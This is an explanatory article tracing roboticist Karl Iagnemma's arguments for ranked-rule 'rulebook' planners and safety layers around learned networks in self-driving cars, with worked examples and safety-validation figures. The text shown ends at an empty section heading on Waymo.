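# Karl Iagnemma on Machine Learning and Rule-Based Planning in Self-Driving Cars

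## Before 2016: hand-written driving logic and the first learned drivers

Karl Iagnemma is a roboticist who co-founded the self-driving car company nuTonomy and later ran its successor, Motional. Since 2016 he has argued that a self-driving car should not depend on a single learned network whose safety nobody can establish. He accepts machine learning, meaning software that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions, but questions how much of the driving it should do and what engineers should build around it. In 2016 the two familiar ways to make a computer take driving decisions were to write the decisions out as code and to train a neural network on recordings of human drivers. Iagnemma rejected both, and the results of the previous decade explain much of why.

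Iagnemma earned his doctorate at MIT in 2001 and led its Robotic Mobility Group until 2013, working on wheeled robots, he told Demaitre (2024) in *Vecna Robotics raises funding, names industry veteran Karl Iagnemma CEO*. His Motional biography lists books on the driverless-vehicle contests of the 2000s. In a 2019 MIT lecture, *Karl Iagnemma & Oscar Beijbom (Aptiv Autonomous Mobility)*, he recalled that one of those contests, in 2007, convinced him the technology might become real. He founded nuTonomy in 2013 with Emilio Frazzoli, an MIT professor whose research group had been turning golf carts into driverless shuttles in Singapore. Delphi, the car-parts supplier now called Aptiv, bought the company in 2017. In 2020 Iagnemma became president and chief executive of Motional, a joint venture between Aptiv and Hyundai. He stepped down as chief executive in 2024, and that November Vecna Robotics,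 which makes driverless forklifts and other warehouse vehicles, named him to the same post.

### One left turn

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a green light to turn left across oncoming traffic. Its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) produce raw measurements. Perception turns these measurements into a description of the road and the objects on it: the light is green, a car is approaching 60 metres away at 15 metres per second, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb of the side street. Prediction estimates what those road users will do next. If the approaching car holds its speed, it will reach the junction in four seconds. The pedestrian may step out.

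If the turn takes five seconds and the other driver will arrive in four, the planner then keeps the car at the line. When a longer gap comes, the planner produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed for each point along it. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands and keeps correcting them as the car drifts from the planned path.

Engineers can use machine learning or written rules at any of these stages. They adopted learning early for perception, because nobody knows how to write rules that recognize a pedestrian from pixels. Prediction can be a line of arithmetic, as in the four-second estimate above, or a model trained on recorded traffic. Control usually uses equations for how a vehicle moves.

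Most of the argument is about the planner. In a rule-based planner, an engineer can look up the hand-written condition that kept the car waiting. A learned planner's decisions come from a model trained on driving data or in simulation. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole, from sensor input to trajectory or control commands. It need not contain a list of cars and pedestrians that an engineer could check when the turn goes wrong.

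### Hand-written decision code

The standard way to write driving decisions by hand was the finite-state machine. It has a finite set of states, a starting state and a transition function, δ(current state, input) = next state. The program is in exactly one state at a time. For the left turn, the states might be "approach", "wait", "turn" and "clear", and the program might move from "wait" to "turn" when the predicted gap exceeds six seconds. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts this kind of logic in a layer above motion planning and control, where it selects the task and other software works out the movement.

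The method had its major public test in the 2007 Urban Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Driverless cars had to merge, pass, park and handle intersections among human drivers and other robots. DARPA received 89 applications and invited 35 teams to qualifying tests at a former air base in Victorville, California. Eleven reached the final and six finished, according to Xconomy's *Despite Strong Showing, MIT Team Finishes Out of the Money*. Carnegie Mellon won, followed by Stanford and Virginia Tech. Virginia Tech (2007) reported that its car covered the 60-mile course in under six hours.

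Finite-state machines were the most common decision method in the DARPA contests, according to the survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), and Stanford's car, Junior, used one. This kind of hand-written logic could drive a car for sixty miles in traffic. Another survey, *Self-Driving Cars* (2019), cautions that the contest presented far fewer kinds of situation than real streets do. In its account, the method's main drawback is the difficulty of modelling uncertainty and complex traffic.

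The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) team's papers about its car, Alice, a converted Ford van, show that difficulty most clearly. *Distributed Mission and Contingency Management for the DARPA Urban Challenge* (Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2008) describes a state machine with two levels. The upper level had modes for roads, open zones, off-road driving, intersections and U-turns, plus "failed" and "paused". Within the road mode, further states determined whether Alice was driving, stopped or reversing, whether it could pass or back up, and how close it could go to obstacles ("safe", "aggressive" or "bare"). Some of the transitions are hard to keep track of. One could happen only if no collision-free path existed, Alice had already switched into a particular state near the same spot more than a set number of times, and the road had only one lane. The counter presumably kept the van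 from repeating the same loop forever.

Caltech had already had trouble with such logic in DARPA's 2005 desert race. One central module handled faults for the whole vehicle, and Wongpiromsarn and Murray attribute the team's failure mainly to that module's inability to respond properly to certain combinations of faults. The module had become too complex to verify. For 2007 the team spread fault handling across several modules so that each could be tested separately.

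The new design also had problems. At the start of the qualifying test for navigation and parking, concrete barriers stood less than a metre from either side of the van, closer than the "safe" setting permitted. Alice's planning software failed repeatedly before it reached a setting that allowed the van to move. Getting out of the start area took about five minutes. Parking took more than ten, again because of the clearance rule, and Alice exceeded the thirty-minute limit. The team then reduced the required clearance and relaxed the tolerance for reaching waypoints, and Alice finished the same course in 23 minutes.

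The merging test did more damage. Alice had to turn left into a loop of 10 to 12 human-driven cars, and in both attempts it behaved unsafely and nearly caused a collision. Wongpiromsarn (2010), in *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems*, explains the mechanism:

1. The path planner produced a path with a sharp left turn while Alice was accelerating from low speed.
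2. The low-level controller limited how fast the steering could move at low speed, to protect the hardware, so Alice could not follow the path closely.
3. A separate obstacle-avoidance component reacted to the deviation by slowing the van down.
4. At the lower speed the steering limit still applied, and the cycle began again.

Burdick, duToit and colleagues report in *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge* that the self-driving van Alice stuttered in the middle of an intersection. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than three hundred miles of field testing had not exposed the fault, because it appeared only under very specific conditions. Alice passed two of the three qualifying tests, but its merging performance kept it out of the final.

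Frazzoli, by then nuTonomy's chief technology officer, used Alice as a cautionary tale in an MIT lecture, *Emilio Frazzoli, CTO, nuTonomy*. He showed a video of the van entering an intersection and then backing out of it, and he blamed a bug in the team's logic that capable people had missed after months of work. Wongpiromsarn's diagnosis fits his argument less well, because the fault she describes came from how the planner, the obstacle avoidance and the steering limit interacted, and no single if-then branch was wrong. A learned planner, or one built on other principles, could fail in the same way if its designers ignored the steering limit. Alice is therefore good evidence that road testing misses rare interactions, but weaker evidence against state machines in particular.

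Frazzoli's own experience is better evidence. *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle* (Leonard et al.) describes MIT's 2007 car, whose fairly general motion planner grew a tree of possible movements and used that one method for lane driving, three-point turns and parking. But Frazzoli recalled that the team still relied on a lot of if-then-else statements and state-machine logic for decisions. He spent "many miserable months" at a naval air base in a rental car, getting in the robot's way and adjusting the logic and its parameters. He concluded that such code was very hard to write and essentially impossible to debug and verify.

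Frazzoli's explanation was that the rules of the road combine in too many ways. He sorted them into about twelve categories, few enough for a sixteen-year-old to learn from a booklet, but how they apply together depends on where the other cars and pedestrians are. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 cases and twenty give more than a million, even without considering distances and speeds. A programmer who writes a response for each case will never finish. Frazzoli thought that learned drivers would have the same problem, since they would need training examples of all those combinations. That second claim is more open to dispute, because learned models are meant to generalise to cases outside their training data, and how well they do so has to be measured.

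nuTonomy's own answer was to rank the rules by priority and use them to compare candidate trajectories. Wongpiromsarn, who had made Alice's failure the motivation for her thesis, later led the company's planning team, according to Iowa State University's *Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn*.

### From camera to steering wheel

Other engineers decided to stop writing these if-then-else rules and train neural networks to drive instead. The idea dated back to at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a car on public roads from images. In the early 2000s, a DARPA-funded project called DAVE used a later kind of network to drive a radio-controlled car through a junk-filled alley. It averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. By 2015, data sets were far larger and processors much faster.

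In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* mentioned two new systems, one from Princeton and one from the chipmaker Nvidia, as examples of using deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to control a car. The two systems are less alike than this grouping suggests.

The Princeton system did not go all the way from camera to controls. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, trained a network to turn one forward-facing image into 13 numbers, among them the car's angle to the road and its distances to lane markings and to the cars ahead. A short hand-written controller did the rest. Its steering command was

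steer = C × (angle − distance from lane centre / road width),

where C is a coefficient that varied with driving conditions. The decision to overtake was an ordinary chain of ifs: when close behind another car, move left if the left lane is available, otherwise right if that is available, otherwise slow down. The camera could not see behind the car, so the designers assumed that it was always faster than the traffic and used a timer to judge when it could safely move back. That works in a video game, which is where they tested it.

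The researchers trained the network on 484,815 images from 12 hours of human play in TORCS, a racing simulator, then tested it in the simulator on tracks and cars not used in training. It drove without collisions at up to 72 km/h. On real roads they tested only perception, and no real car drove itself. They ran the network on smartphone video, with no measured distances to compare against, and trained a separate network to estimate distances in KITTI, a set of recordings from European streets. That network's average position error was about 6.3 metres, practically the same as that of a conventional car detector.

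For comparison, Chen and colleagues also built a network that mapped images directly to steering. It followed an empty track easily, but in traffic it steered erratically and often hit the car in front. Part of their explanation is that human drivers do different things in near-identical situations. If half of them pass a slow car on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its average squared error can learn to steer between the two, straight at the slow car. This is a problem for naive imitation, but the comparison network also had only a little over 80,000 images of driving in traffic, about a sixth of what the main system had, so its crashes do not show how far the direct approach could go.

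A learned network steered Nvidia's car but controlled nothing else. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) wanted to avoid both hand-picked features, such as lane markings, and the "if, then, else" rules that depend on them. Their network took the image from one front camera and produced one number, the inverse of the turning radius. They collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained the network to match the driver's steering, using only the stretches where the driver stayed in a lane.

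A car trained only to copy good driving never learns how to recover from a mistake, and small errors carry it off the road. To teach recovery, the team added training images from two side cameras and artificially shifted or rotated views, each labelled with the steering that would return the car to position within two seconds.

They tested first in simulation, on recordings that covered about 100 miles and three hours of driving. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and charged six seconds for it:

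autonomy = (1 − interventions × 6 s / elapsed time) × 100.

In road tests, Bojarski and colleagues found that the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in simulation, that works out at twelve takeovers an hour, or one every five minutes. The car also covered ten miles of a multi-lane highway without a takeover. The 98 per cent figure left out lane changes and turns from one road to another, so it did not cover the left turn at the green light, with its oncoming car and pedestrian. They describe no separate safety checks around the network, so the person in the driver's seat was the backstop.

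A larger network might be able to learn the turn, but the objection Iagnemma raised in the MIT Technology Review article would still apply. He said an end-to-end system is a black box trained on examples of safe driving "whose output is a fairly inscrutable function". Bojarski and colleagues acknowledged that they could not cleanly separate the parts of their network that recognised the road from the parts that steered, and they listed methods for verifying its robustness as future work. When Alice stuttered in the intersection, engineers could trace the fault to a planner, a braking rule and a steering limit. Nvidia's network had about 250,000 learned parameters, none of which corresponded to a rule anyone had written.

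## 2016 to 2018: ranked rules for decisions, learning for perception

nuTonomy built its planner from rules that people had written down. Ackerman, in *nuTonomy to Test World's First Fully Autonomous Taxi Service in Singapore*, an interview for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, asked Iagnemma in 2016 what was unusual about the company's way of making driving decisions. Iagnemma called it "formal logic". Engineers give the car a list of rules, such as the rules of the road, and a list of preferences about how people drive, and they rank the items. Colliding with something is forbidden, while other items are things the car should do if it can. Algorithms then translate the ranked list into logical structures that engineers can verify. By that he meant they could be sure the structures "exactly represent and adhere to the rules that we define".

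Iagnemma's complaint about hand-written if-then code was that when there are many rules and the traffic is complex, it is very difficult to convince yourself that the code matches the rules you wanted.

Ranking the rules also gave the car a principled way to break one. Iagnemma said that human drivers break rules almost every time they drive, and that a car that never did would be safe but not much use to its passengers. He wanted it to drive like an "average, reasonable, confident, safe driver". He acknowledged that nuTonomy had no procedure for ethical decisions in emergencies, and said he knew of no other group that had one.

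The company used machine learning for tasks such as interpreting sensor data, but not to decide how the car should drive. In IEEE Spectrum's *After Mastering Singapore's Streets, NuTonomy's Robo-taxis Are Poised to Take on New Cities* (2017), the chief operating officer, Doug Parker, explains why: "Machine learning is like a black box." Welsh, in *How do you teach a driverless car to drive?*, calls deciding what a car ought to do "normative control".

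### How the planner chose a trajectory

The fullest technical account with Iagnemma's name on it is a patent that nuTonomy applied for in March 2016. Frazzoli and Iagnemma (2017), in *Facilitating vehicle driving and self-driving*, describe a cycle that runs continuously while the car drives:

1. Perception supplies an estimate of where the car and the relevant objects around it are, and how they are moving.
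2. The planner tries out different ways of controlling the car from that starting point and simulates what the car and the other road users would do. Each simulated stretch of driving becomes a branch in a growing graph.
3. Another program labels each stretch with statements that are true of it, such as "the ego vehicle is in the right lane" ("ego vehicle" is the field's term for the self-driving car itself). The planner throws out any stretch that hits a fixed object.
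4. The planner scores the remaining stretches for rule violations, with a separate total for each level of priority.
5. It finds the route through the graph with the lowest cost, sends the first stretch to the controller and updates the graph.

In the patent's example, a trajectory's cost lists its path length, lane boundaries crossed and expected collisions, with collisions counting most. A trajectory with cost (25, 4, 0) ranks above one with cost (10, 2, 1) because the shorter one has an expected collision. A third, with cost (12, 0, 0), ranks above both.

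For step 2, nuTonomy used RRT*, a variant of the rapidly exploring random tree, or RRT. RRT picks a random point, finds the nearest point already in the tree and grows a branch towards the new one if nothing is in the way. It finds a path quickly, but often a poor one. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, proved that under mild conditions the quality of RRT's path almost surely converges to something worse than the best possible. Whenever their RRT* adds a point, it connects it through the neighbour that gives the best route from the start, then reroutes other neighbours through the new point where that improves their routes. This makes the path's quality converge to the optimum as the number of samples grows.

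That guarantee holds only as the number of candidates approaches infinity, but a car has to act on what it has found so far. Frazzoli and Iagnemma give about 200 candidates a second as a typical rate. The 2011 proof also leaves out constraints on how a vehicle can move, such as a car's inability to slide sideways.

Even so, generating candidates and checking them avoids the explosion of cases that had made if-then code unworkable. Frazzoli pointed out in his MIT lecture that the work of checking one candidate grows only in proportion to the number of rules. Testing 200 candidates against 15 rules takes 3,000 checks.

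The checking is "formal" because engineers write each rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "do not enter the junction until the light is green". A standard algorithm converts the formula into a finite-state machine that accepts sequences obeying the rule. nuTonomy therefore still used state machines, but software now generated them, and they checked trajectories instead of issuing driving decisions. If a machine rejects a trajectory, the planner measures the violation by how many labels it would have to delete from the trajectory for the machine to accept it.

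Alice, the Caltech van, stopped because its planner commanded turns that its steering could not follow. Because nuTonomy's planner simulates the car's response to its controller, it could also detect such a steering limit in advance, if engineers had included it in the model.

### Rulebooks

nuTonomy's researchers later gave the ranked list a general mathematical form, the rulebook. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, set out the definition. Iagnemma is not among the paper's authors, though Frazzoli and Wongpiromsarn are, and it cites his patent.

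The definition compares complete outcomes, each of which includes the trajectories of the car and of everyone around it. A rule is a violation function r that assigns every outcome x a number r(x) of zero or more. Zero means full compliance and a larger number means a worse violation. A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with an order of priority, in which two rules may share a rank or have no ranking relative to each other. The rulebook then orders the outcomes:

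x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

An outcome may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves down the list only if they tie, as in alphabetical order.

Censi and colleagues point out that a violation function that scores 0 for obeying the speed limit and 1 for any violation is of little use once the car has to speed, because one second over the limit scores the same as a minute. Counting the time spent over the limit fixes that. They suggest scoring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision still brakes as hard as it can. Engineers write the top-ranked safety rules themselves, but a program can learn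 some of the lower-ranked rules from observed driving. No outcome counts as infeasible because, as Frazzoli said in his lecture, a planner is still driving a car when it reports "no solution."

### A double-parked car

Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 8 metres per second comes up behind a double-parked car, and its planner looks ten seconds ahead. The rulebook has three rules, in order of priority: do not collide, keep moving, do not cross the centreline. IEEE Spectrum describes the same kind of case, in which nuTonomy's car crosses the line to maintain its speed. The figures below are invented.

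If the car waits, it brakes for four seconds and stands still for the other six. If it crosses at once, it is over the centreline from the first second to the fifth. If an oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second, the two would meet after 60 / (8 + 10) = 3.3 seconds, while the self-driving car is still on the wrong side of the road.

| Situation and candidate | Closing speed at impact (m/s) | Time stopped (s) | Time over the centreline (s) |
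|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road: wait | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Clear road: cross at once | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Oncoming car: wait | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Oncoming car: cross at once | 18 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Oncoming car: stop, let it pass, then cross | 0 | 1 | 4 |

On the clear road, neither candidate causes a collision, so the planner compares the time stopped. Crossing wins, 0 to 6, and the planner doesn't compare the centreline column. With the oncoming car, crossing at once loses on the top rule, whatever its other scores. Waiting beats it, but stopping briefly and then crossing beats both. The planner needs no specific instruction for "parked car plus oncoming car", as long as stopping briefly and then crossing is among its candidate trajectories.

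Changing the order of the rules changes how the car drives. Censi and colleagues ran their planner on a similar case, in which a stationary vehicle partly blocked the lane and the car had to choose between leaving it plenty of room and staying in its lane. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher, but stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher.

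Strict ranking can also leave a car stuck behind a parked vehicle. Perception and prediction are uncertain, so an engineer might want to score each option by its probability of collision. If overtaking scored 0.001 and standing still scored 0, no amount of delay would justify overtaking, and the car would wait until the parked vehicle left. Engineers can treat tiny risks as zero or, as the patent allows, give two rules the same priority and trade them off with weights. But someone then has to choose the threshold or weight, because the logic doesn't determine it.

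nuTonomy's cars did tend towards excessive caution. On a test ride in Singapore, IEEE Spectrum's reporter found that the car slowed to a crawl at the faintest suspicion that a pedestrian might step out, and the safety driver sometimes had to take over to get it moving. The article attributes this to mistrust of people that nuTonomy had deliberately designed into the software, so it is not evidence against ranking as such.

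### Changing sides of the road

In the 2019 lecture that Iagnemma and Beijbom gave at MIT, a student asked how the same car coped with both Las Vegas and Singapore. Iagnemma credited the rulebook. He described an engineer who has written a finite-state machine by hand for driving on the right and is told to adapt it for driving on the left by Monday. Flipping the transitions would be a "huge pain", he said, and it would be very difficult to check that the outputs were correct in every situation. With a rulebook, engineers could reassign rules and change their priorities or weights without changing the decision-making engine.

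Censi and colleagues support part of this with a theorem. They imagine a base rulebook that applies everywhere, with local rules added for each place, such as which side of the road to drive on. If engineers add a rule at the bottom of the ranking, or rank two rules that had no set order, every strict preference in the original rulebook stays the same. This lets them adapt the car to a new country without undoing the safety priorities at the top. But the theorem does not cover a rule inserted in the middle, so engineers have to add the rule about which side to drive on before the comfort rules that belong beneath it.

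Iagnemma gave no figures for how much work the rulebook saved, so the argument still rests on the design alone. It is persuasive for decisions, and the idea lasted longer than nuTonomy. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2023), a paper largely by Motional researchers, applies prioritised rules to vehicle control.

### What a proof would cover

IEEE Spectrum's 2017 article says formal logic provably guarantees that the car will obey the rules it needs to stay safe, even in situations for which it is otherwise unprepared. In 2016, Iagnemma had told Ackerman that the logical structures would match the rules. That claim is narrower and easier to defend, because it concerns the decision logic and assumes the description of the road is correct.

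In the double-parked car example, if perception misses the oncoming vehicle, crossing at once again scores (0, 0, 4). Following the rulebook, the planner selects that option and drives the car into a collision at 18 metres per second. A missed pedestrian would have the same effect. In practice, the planner's input is often a probability. Frazzoli gave the example of a vision system that is 80 per cent confident there is a pedestrian ahead, when swerving might kill a bystander. He said nobody knew where to set the boundary for swerving. He also thought the rules should apply to what the car actually did, regardless of what it had detected, because otherwise a company could escape blame by removing sensors. By that standard, a proof about the planner alone cannot show that the car obeys the rules.

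The rules may also be wrong or missing. Frazzoli said he had once expected that he would only need to translate the rules of the road into formal language. When he read them closely, he found them incomplete and inconsistent, and he could not find a mathematical definition of right of way anywhere. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and they estimate that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rules as specific as "do not scare farm animals".

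In one of their experiments, changing the ranking of the rules changes which vehicle the car hits. The planner is fed a scene in which two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second. At the permitted braking rate the car needs nearly 13 metres to stop, so it will hit one of them. With a single collision rule, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the vehicle there at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks above avoiding those that a third party causes, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle travelling the wrong way, with a harder impact. The planner follows its rulebook in both cases. Censi and colleagues conclude that such priorities should be set in regulation, after public debate, rather than by engineers.

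Gill Pratt, then head of the Toyota Research Institute, raised a different difficulty in the 2017 article. He agreed that "the promise of formal methods is provable correctness", but thought them harder to apply where automated cars share the road with human drivers. The objection is serious because the planner scores predicted trajectories, and a human driver can do something the prediction left out. Frazzoli conceded much the same, saying that everything would be fine if every vehicle planned this way, but that humans introduce a lot of uncertainty. Khaw (2017), in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, also listed safe coexistence with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians among the problems still to solve. He cited industry experts who expected that to take 10 to 15 years.

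Parker replied that accidents would still happen, but that nuTonomy could at least explain them. The company could check afterwards whether the car had done the right thing and, if not, why. "With formal logic, it's very easy," he said. Welsh gives an example where this would help. In March 2017 an Uber test car crashed after it drove at 38 miles per hour through a junction with a blocked view and a turning car failed to give way. The police did not blame Uber, but one analyst called its car's speed careless. Welsh, who understood Uber's cars to run on deep learning, notes that such a system has no single line of code for slowing down when the view is blocked. Engineers with a rulebook could look for that rule, find it missing and add it, but to prevent a crash they would have to think of the rule beforehand.

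nuTonomy had already had an accident of its own. On 18 October 2016 one of its cars, with two engineers aboard, hit a lorry at low speed while changing lanes in Singapore, as Liang (2016), in *Self-driving car hits truck in Singapore; no injuries*, reported. The company suspended its trials and the next month blamed an "extremely rare combination of software anomalies", according to the Singapore motoring magazine Torque. The anomalies had affected how the car detected other vehicles and how it responded to them, so the fault reached beyond the ranking of rules into perception. nuTonomy said that it had corrected the software and tested the changes in simulation and on private roads. That supports Parker's claim that the company could trace a crash and fix its cause, but the published explanation did not identify the faulty components or say whether the decision logic had made the diagnosis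 easy.

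## 2019: doubts about a single network, and a safety layer around learning

Iagnemma made his 2016 remark about the "inscrutable function" shortly after a fatal crash in Florida in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry. He also told MIT Technology Review that he feared a knee-jerk reaction, in which people would conclude that "a single accident means that the developers were reckless". So he expected self-driving cars to crash occasionally. He objected to end-to-end networks because engineers could not predict how often one would crash or explain why it had crashed.

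Iagnemma gave the full argument in the 2019 lecture with Beijbom. He recalled that a few years earlier, people in the field had thought a single learned black box could turn pixels into the commands that move the car. He said he had never believed this, mostly because of safety. Even if engineers could train a network to approximate good driving accurately, they would still have to convince themselves that it was safe, which he thought was "very, very hard". Better evidence about the network might answer this objection, but improving its driving alone would not.

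### Data, implementation and algorithm

Iagnemma divided the problem of validation into three kinds of trust. One is trust in the data. If a company trains its network on daytime recordings and then runs cars around the clock, the network will probably have problems at night. Outside firms usually label the recordings, and they may miss things. Later in the lecture, Oscar Beijbom, Aptiv's machine-learning lead, showed an example from KITTI, a set of European street recordings. His team's detector had found a man on a ladder whom the labeller had not marked as a person.

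Engineers also have to trust the implementation, since a good algorithm can be badly coded or run on poor hardware. This applies just as much to a rule-based planner, as nuTonomy's collision with a lorry in Singapore had shown.

Learning makes the algorithm harder to trust. Iagnemma said the events that matter most in driving are very rare, so a network has to get them right after training on few examples. He also wanted stability, so that a small change in the input would not produce a wild change in the output. Image classifiers were known to fail this requirement. He described one that recognized a turtle but labelled it a machine gun after someone added noise too faint for a human to see. A self-driving car must not mistake a stop sign for a yield sign because there is a strip of duct tape on it.

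Stability is harder to define for a planner than for a sign detector, because a small change in input should sometimes change the planner's decision. At the green light, a slightly faster oncoming car should sometimes change "go" into "wait". Engineers would therefore have to show that small changes in traffic change the decision only when they should.

Iagnemma also imagined a fatal crash that happened anyway because of a learned planner's trajectory. The company would have to explain why the planner produced that trajectory at that moment. He expected regulators to require such explanations, but he was unsure when, or whether, anyone would be able to give one to a technical audience, let alone "a lay jury".

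### Where 275 million miles comes from

Iagnemma cited a figure from RAND, a policy research organisation, to show how little test driving can prove. It comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report of 2016. They started from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that a car's rate is no worse than F, testers need that chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

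(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Iagnemma loosely described this as the distance "without a crash", but it is the distance without a death. For reported crashes of all kinds, which are far more common, the same formula gives 1.6 million miles.

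Even a car with half the human death rate would have only about a 22 per cent chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent improvement over human drivers.

Iagnemma estimated that the whole industry had driven 12 to 14 million autonomous miles by then, about a twentieth of the RAND distance. It had used hundreds of software versions in many different places, while the calculation is based on one unchanging system.

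That led him to the question he said kept many people up at night, which was whether a company that changes one line of validated software has to validate all of it again. Doing so would make every improvement slow and expensive, but the changed line might be the most important one in the program. Moving the same software to a similar city raises the same problem. Hand-written code has it too, but an engineer can at least trace which parts of a program use a changed line, whereas retraining a network can alter all its parameters at once.

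Iagnemma expected companies to combine road driving with simulation and repeated tests on recorded data, and to build a statistical argument from all of it, rather than drive hundreds of millions of miles on each version. Simulation also has limits. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), the researcher Anthony Corso compares the method to a video game in reverse, where the testing program wins by making the car crash. In city traffic the program can always find some way to cause a crash, so engineers need to know which failures are likely. Only two of the nine tools his team surveyed did more than look for any failure at all. Corso said that proving a complete driving system has no failures takes too much computation.

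### Caging the learning

Iagnemma concluded that engineers could use a neural network if they made it one module and surrounded it with something they could make rigorous claims about. He called this "caging the learning". In his diagram, a safety system underpins a learned trajectory proposer, which runs on a powerful computer that may not meet automotive reliability standards.

He expected carmakers' existing safety methods to apply to the whole system. Functional safety deals with malfunctions, such as a computer that freezes halfway through a turn. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, deals with cases where every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. For example, a neural network can fail to recognize a pedestrian in an unusual pose.

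This was a change from 2016, when nuTonomy kept learning out of driving decisions and its rulebook chose among trajectories that a conventional search had generated. In the 2019 design, a network could propose the plan itself. Iagnemma said only that there "may be a path" to using networks this way, and he still defended rulebooks in the same lecture. That July, in Affectiva's *Balancing Challenges and Potential* (2019), he said Aptiv relied on what it called "Structured AI" to make the right decision on the road. He would accept the cage as a design, but he did not claim that Aptiv's cars already used it.

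A simple braking check shows why the outer system can be easier to verify than the network. The figures are invented. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second, there is a stationary obstacle 35 metres ahead, and the learned planner proposes to carry on. The safety layer assumes a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. The distance the car needs to stop is

speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres.

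Braking now passes the check with almost nine metres to spare. Waiting one more second adds 15 metres, bringing the total to 41.25 metres, which fails the check.

If the layer repeats the check every tenth of a second, it can let the planner continue for half a second, which leaves 27.5 metres. Another tenth of a second would leave 26 metres, which is too little, so the layer rejects the proposal and brakes. The car stops 1.25 metres short of the obstacle. The check does not depend on why the network proposed continuing. An engineer can check the layer's formula by hand, which nobody can do for a network with 250,000 learned parameters.

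### What a cage can miss

The formula works only if its inputs are accurate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the check still lets it continue for the same half-second, and it hits the obstacle at about 8 metres per second.

A worse case is an obstacle that neither system detects. Beijbom's half of the lecture included a child on a bicycle whom his team's lidar detector had missed. If the planner and the safety layer both get their list of objects from that detector, the layer will approve a trajectory straight through the child, even if its calculations are correct.

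Engineers usually address this by giving the safety layer its own sensors, such as a radar or a second lidar, with simpler software that reacts to anything solid in the car's path without recognizing it. Suppose each system misses one obstacle in a thousand. If the misses are unrelated, both systems miss the same obstacle once in a million. If a tenth of the planner's misses have a cause that also blinds the safety layer, such as heavy spray, both miss it about once in ten thousand, a hundred times as often. Separate computers, software and training data also reduce shared failures, but engineers have to measure how independent the two systems are.

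A check can also be too strict. A car might follow another at 15 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres. If the safety layer treats the vehicle ahead as a stationary obstacle, it requires a gap of 26.25 metres and brakes in ordinary traffic. If it assumes the vehicle ahead will brake no harder than 6 metres per second squared, 7.5 metres is enough. Engineers have to decide how badly they expect other people to drive, and every pessimistic assumption rules out some useful manoeuvre, such as a merge or a left turn.

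Motional's engineers later measured this drawback. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a wrapper that takes a rough trajectory from any planner and turns it into limits on where the car may be at each moment. An optimiser then finds a comfortable trajectory within those limits. Iagnemma did not co-write the paper, and the wrapper is looser than his cage because it repairs the network's plan instead of accepting or rejecting it.

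They tested it on a network trained to imitate human drivers, in 1,602 simulated half-minute scenes built from Motional's driving in Las Vegas:

| Wrapper setting | Front collisions per scene | Distance per scene (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the network's plan, ignores obstacles | 0.057 | 215 |
| Avoids obstacles, keeps close to the network's timing | 0.008 | 136 |
| Avoids obstacles, ignores the network's timing | 0.019 | 183 |

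The strictest setting reduced collisions by 86 per cent and the distance travelled by 37 per cent. Loosening it restored much of the distance but more than doubled the remaining collisions. Heim and colleagues note that the limits cannot prevent every collision, because they depend on predictions of what other road users will do, which may be wrong.

On a private track, the safety driver had to take over twice when the wrapper didn't account for other vehicles, and never when it did. But the network kept getting stuck after the car had stopped, for reasons unrelated to the wrapper, and the team kept it off public roads. A safety layer can block a bad plan, but it can't get the car moving again if the planner has no good one.

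### What Waymo's miles show

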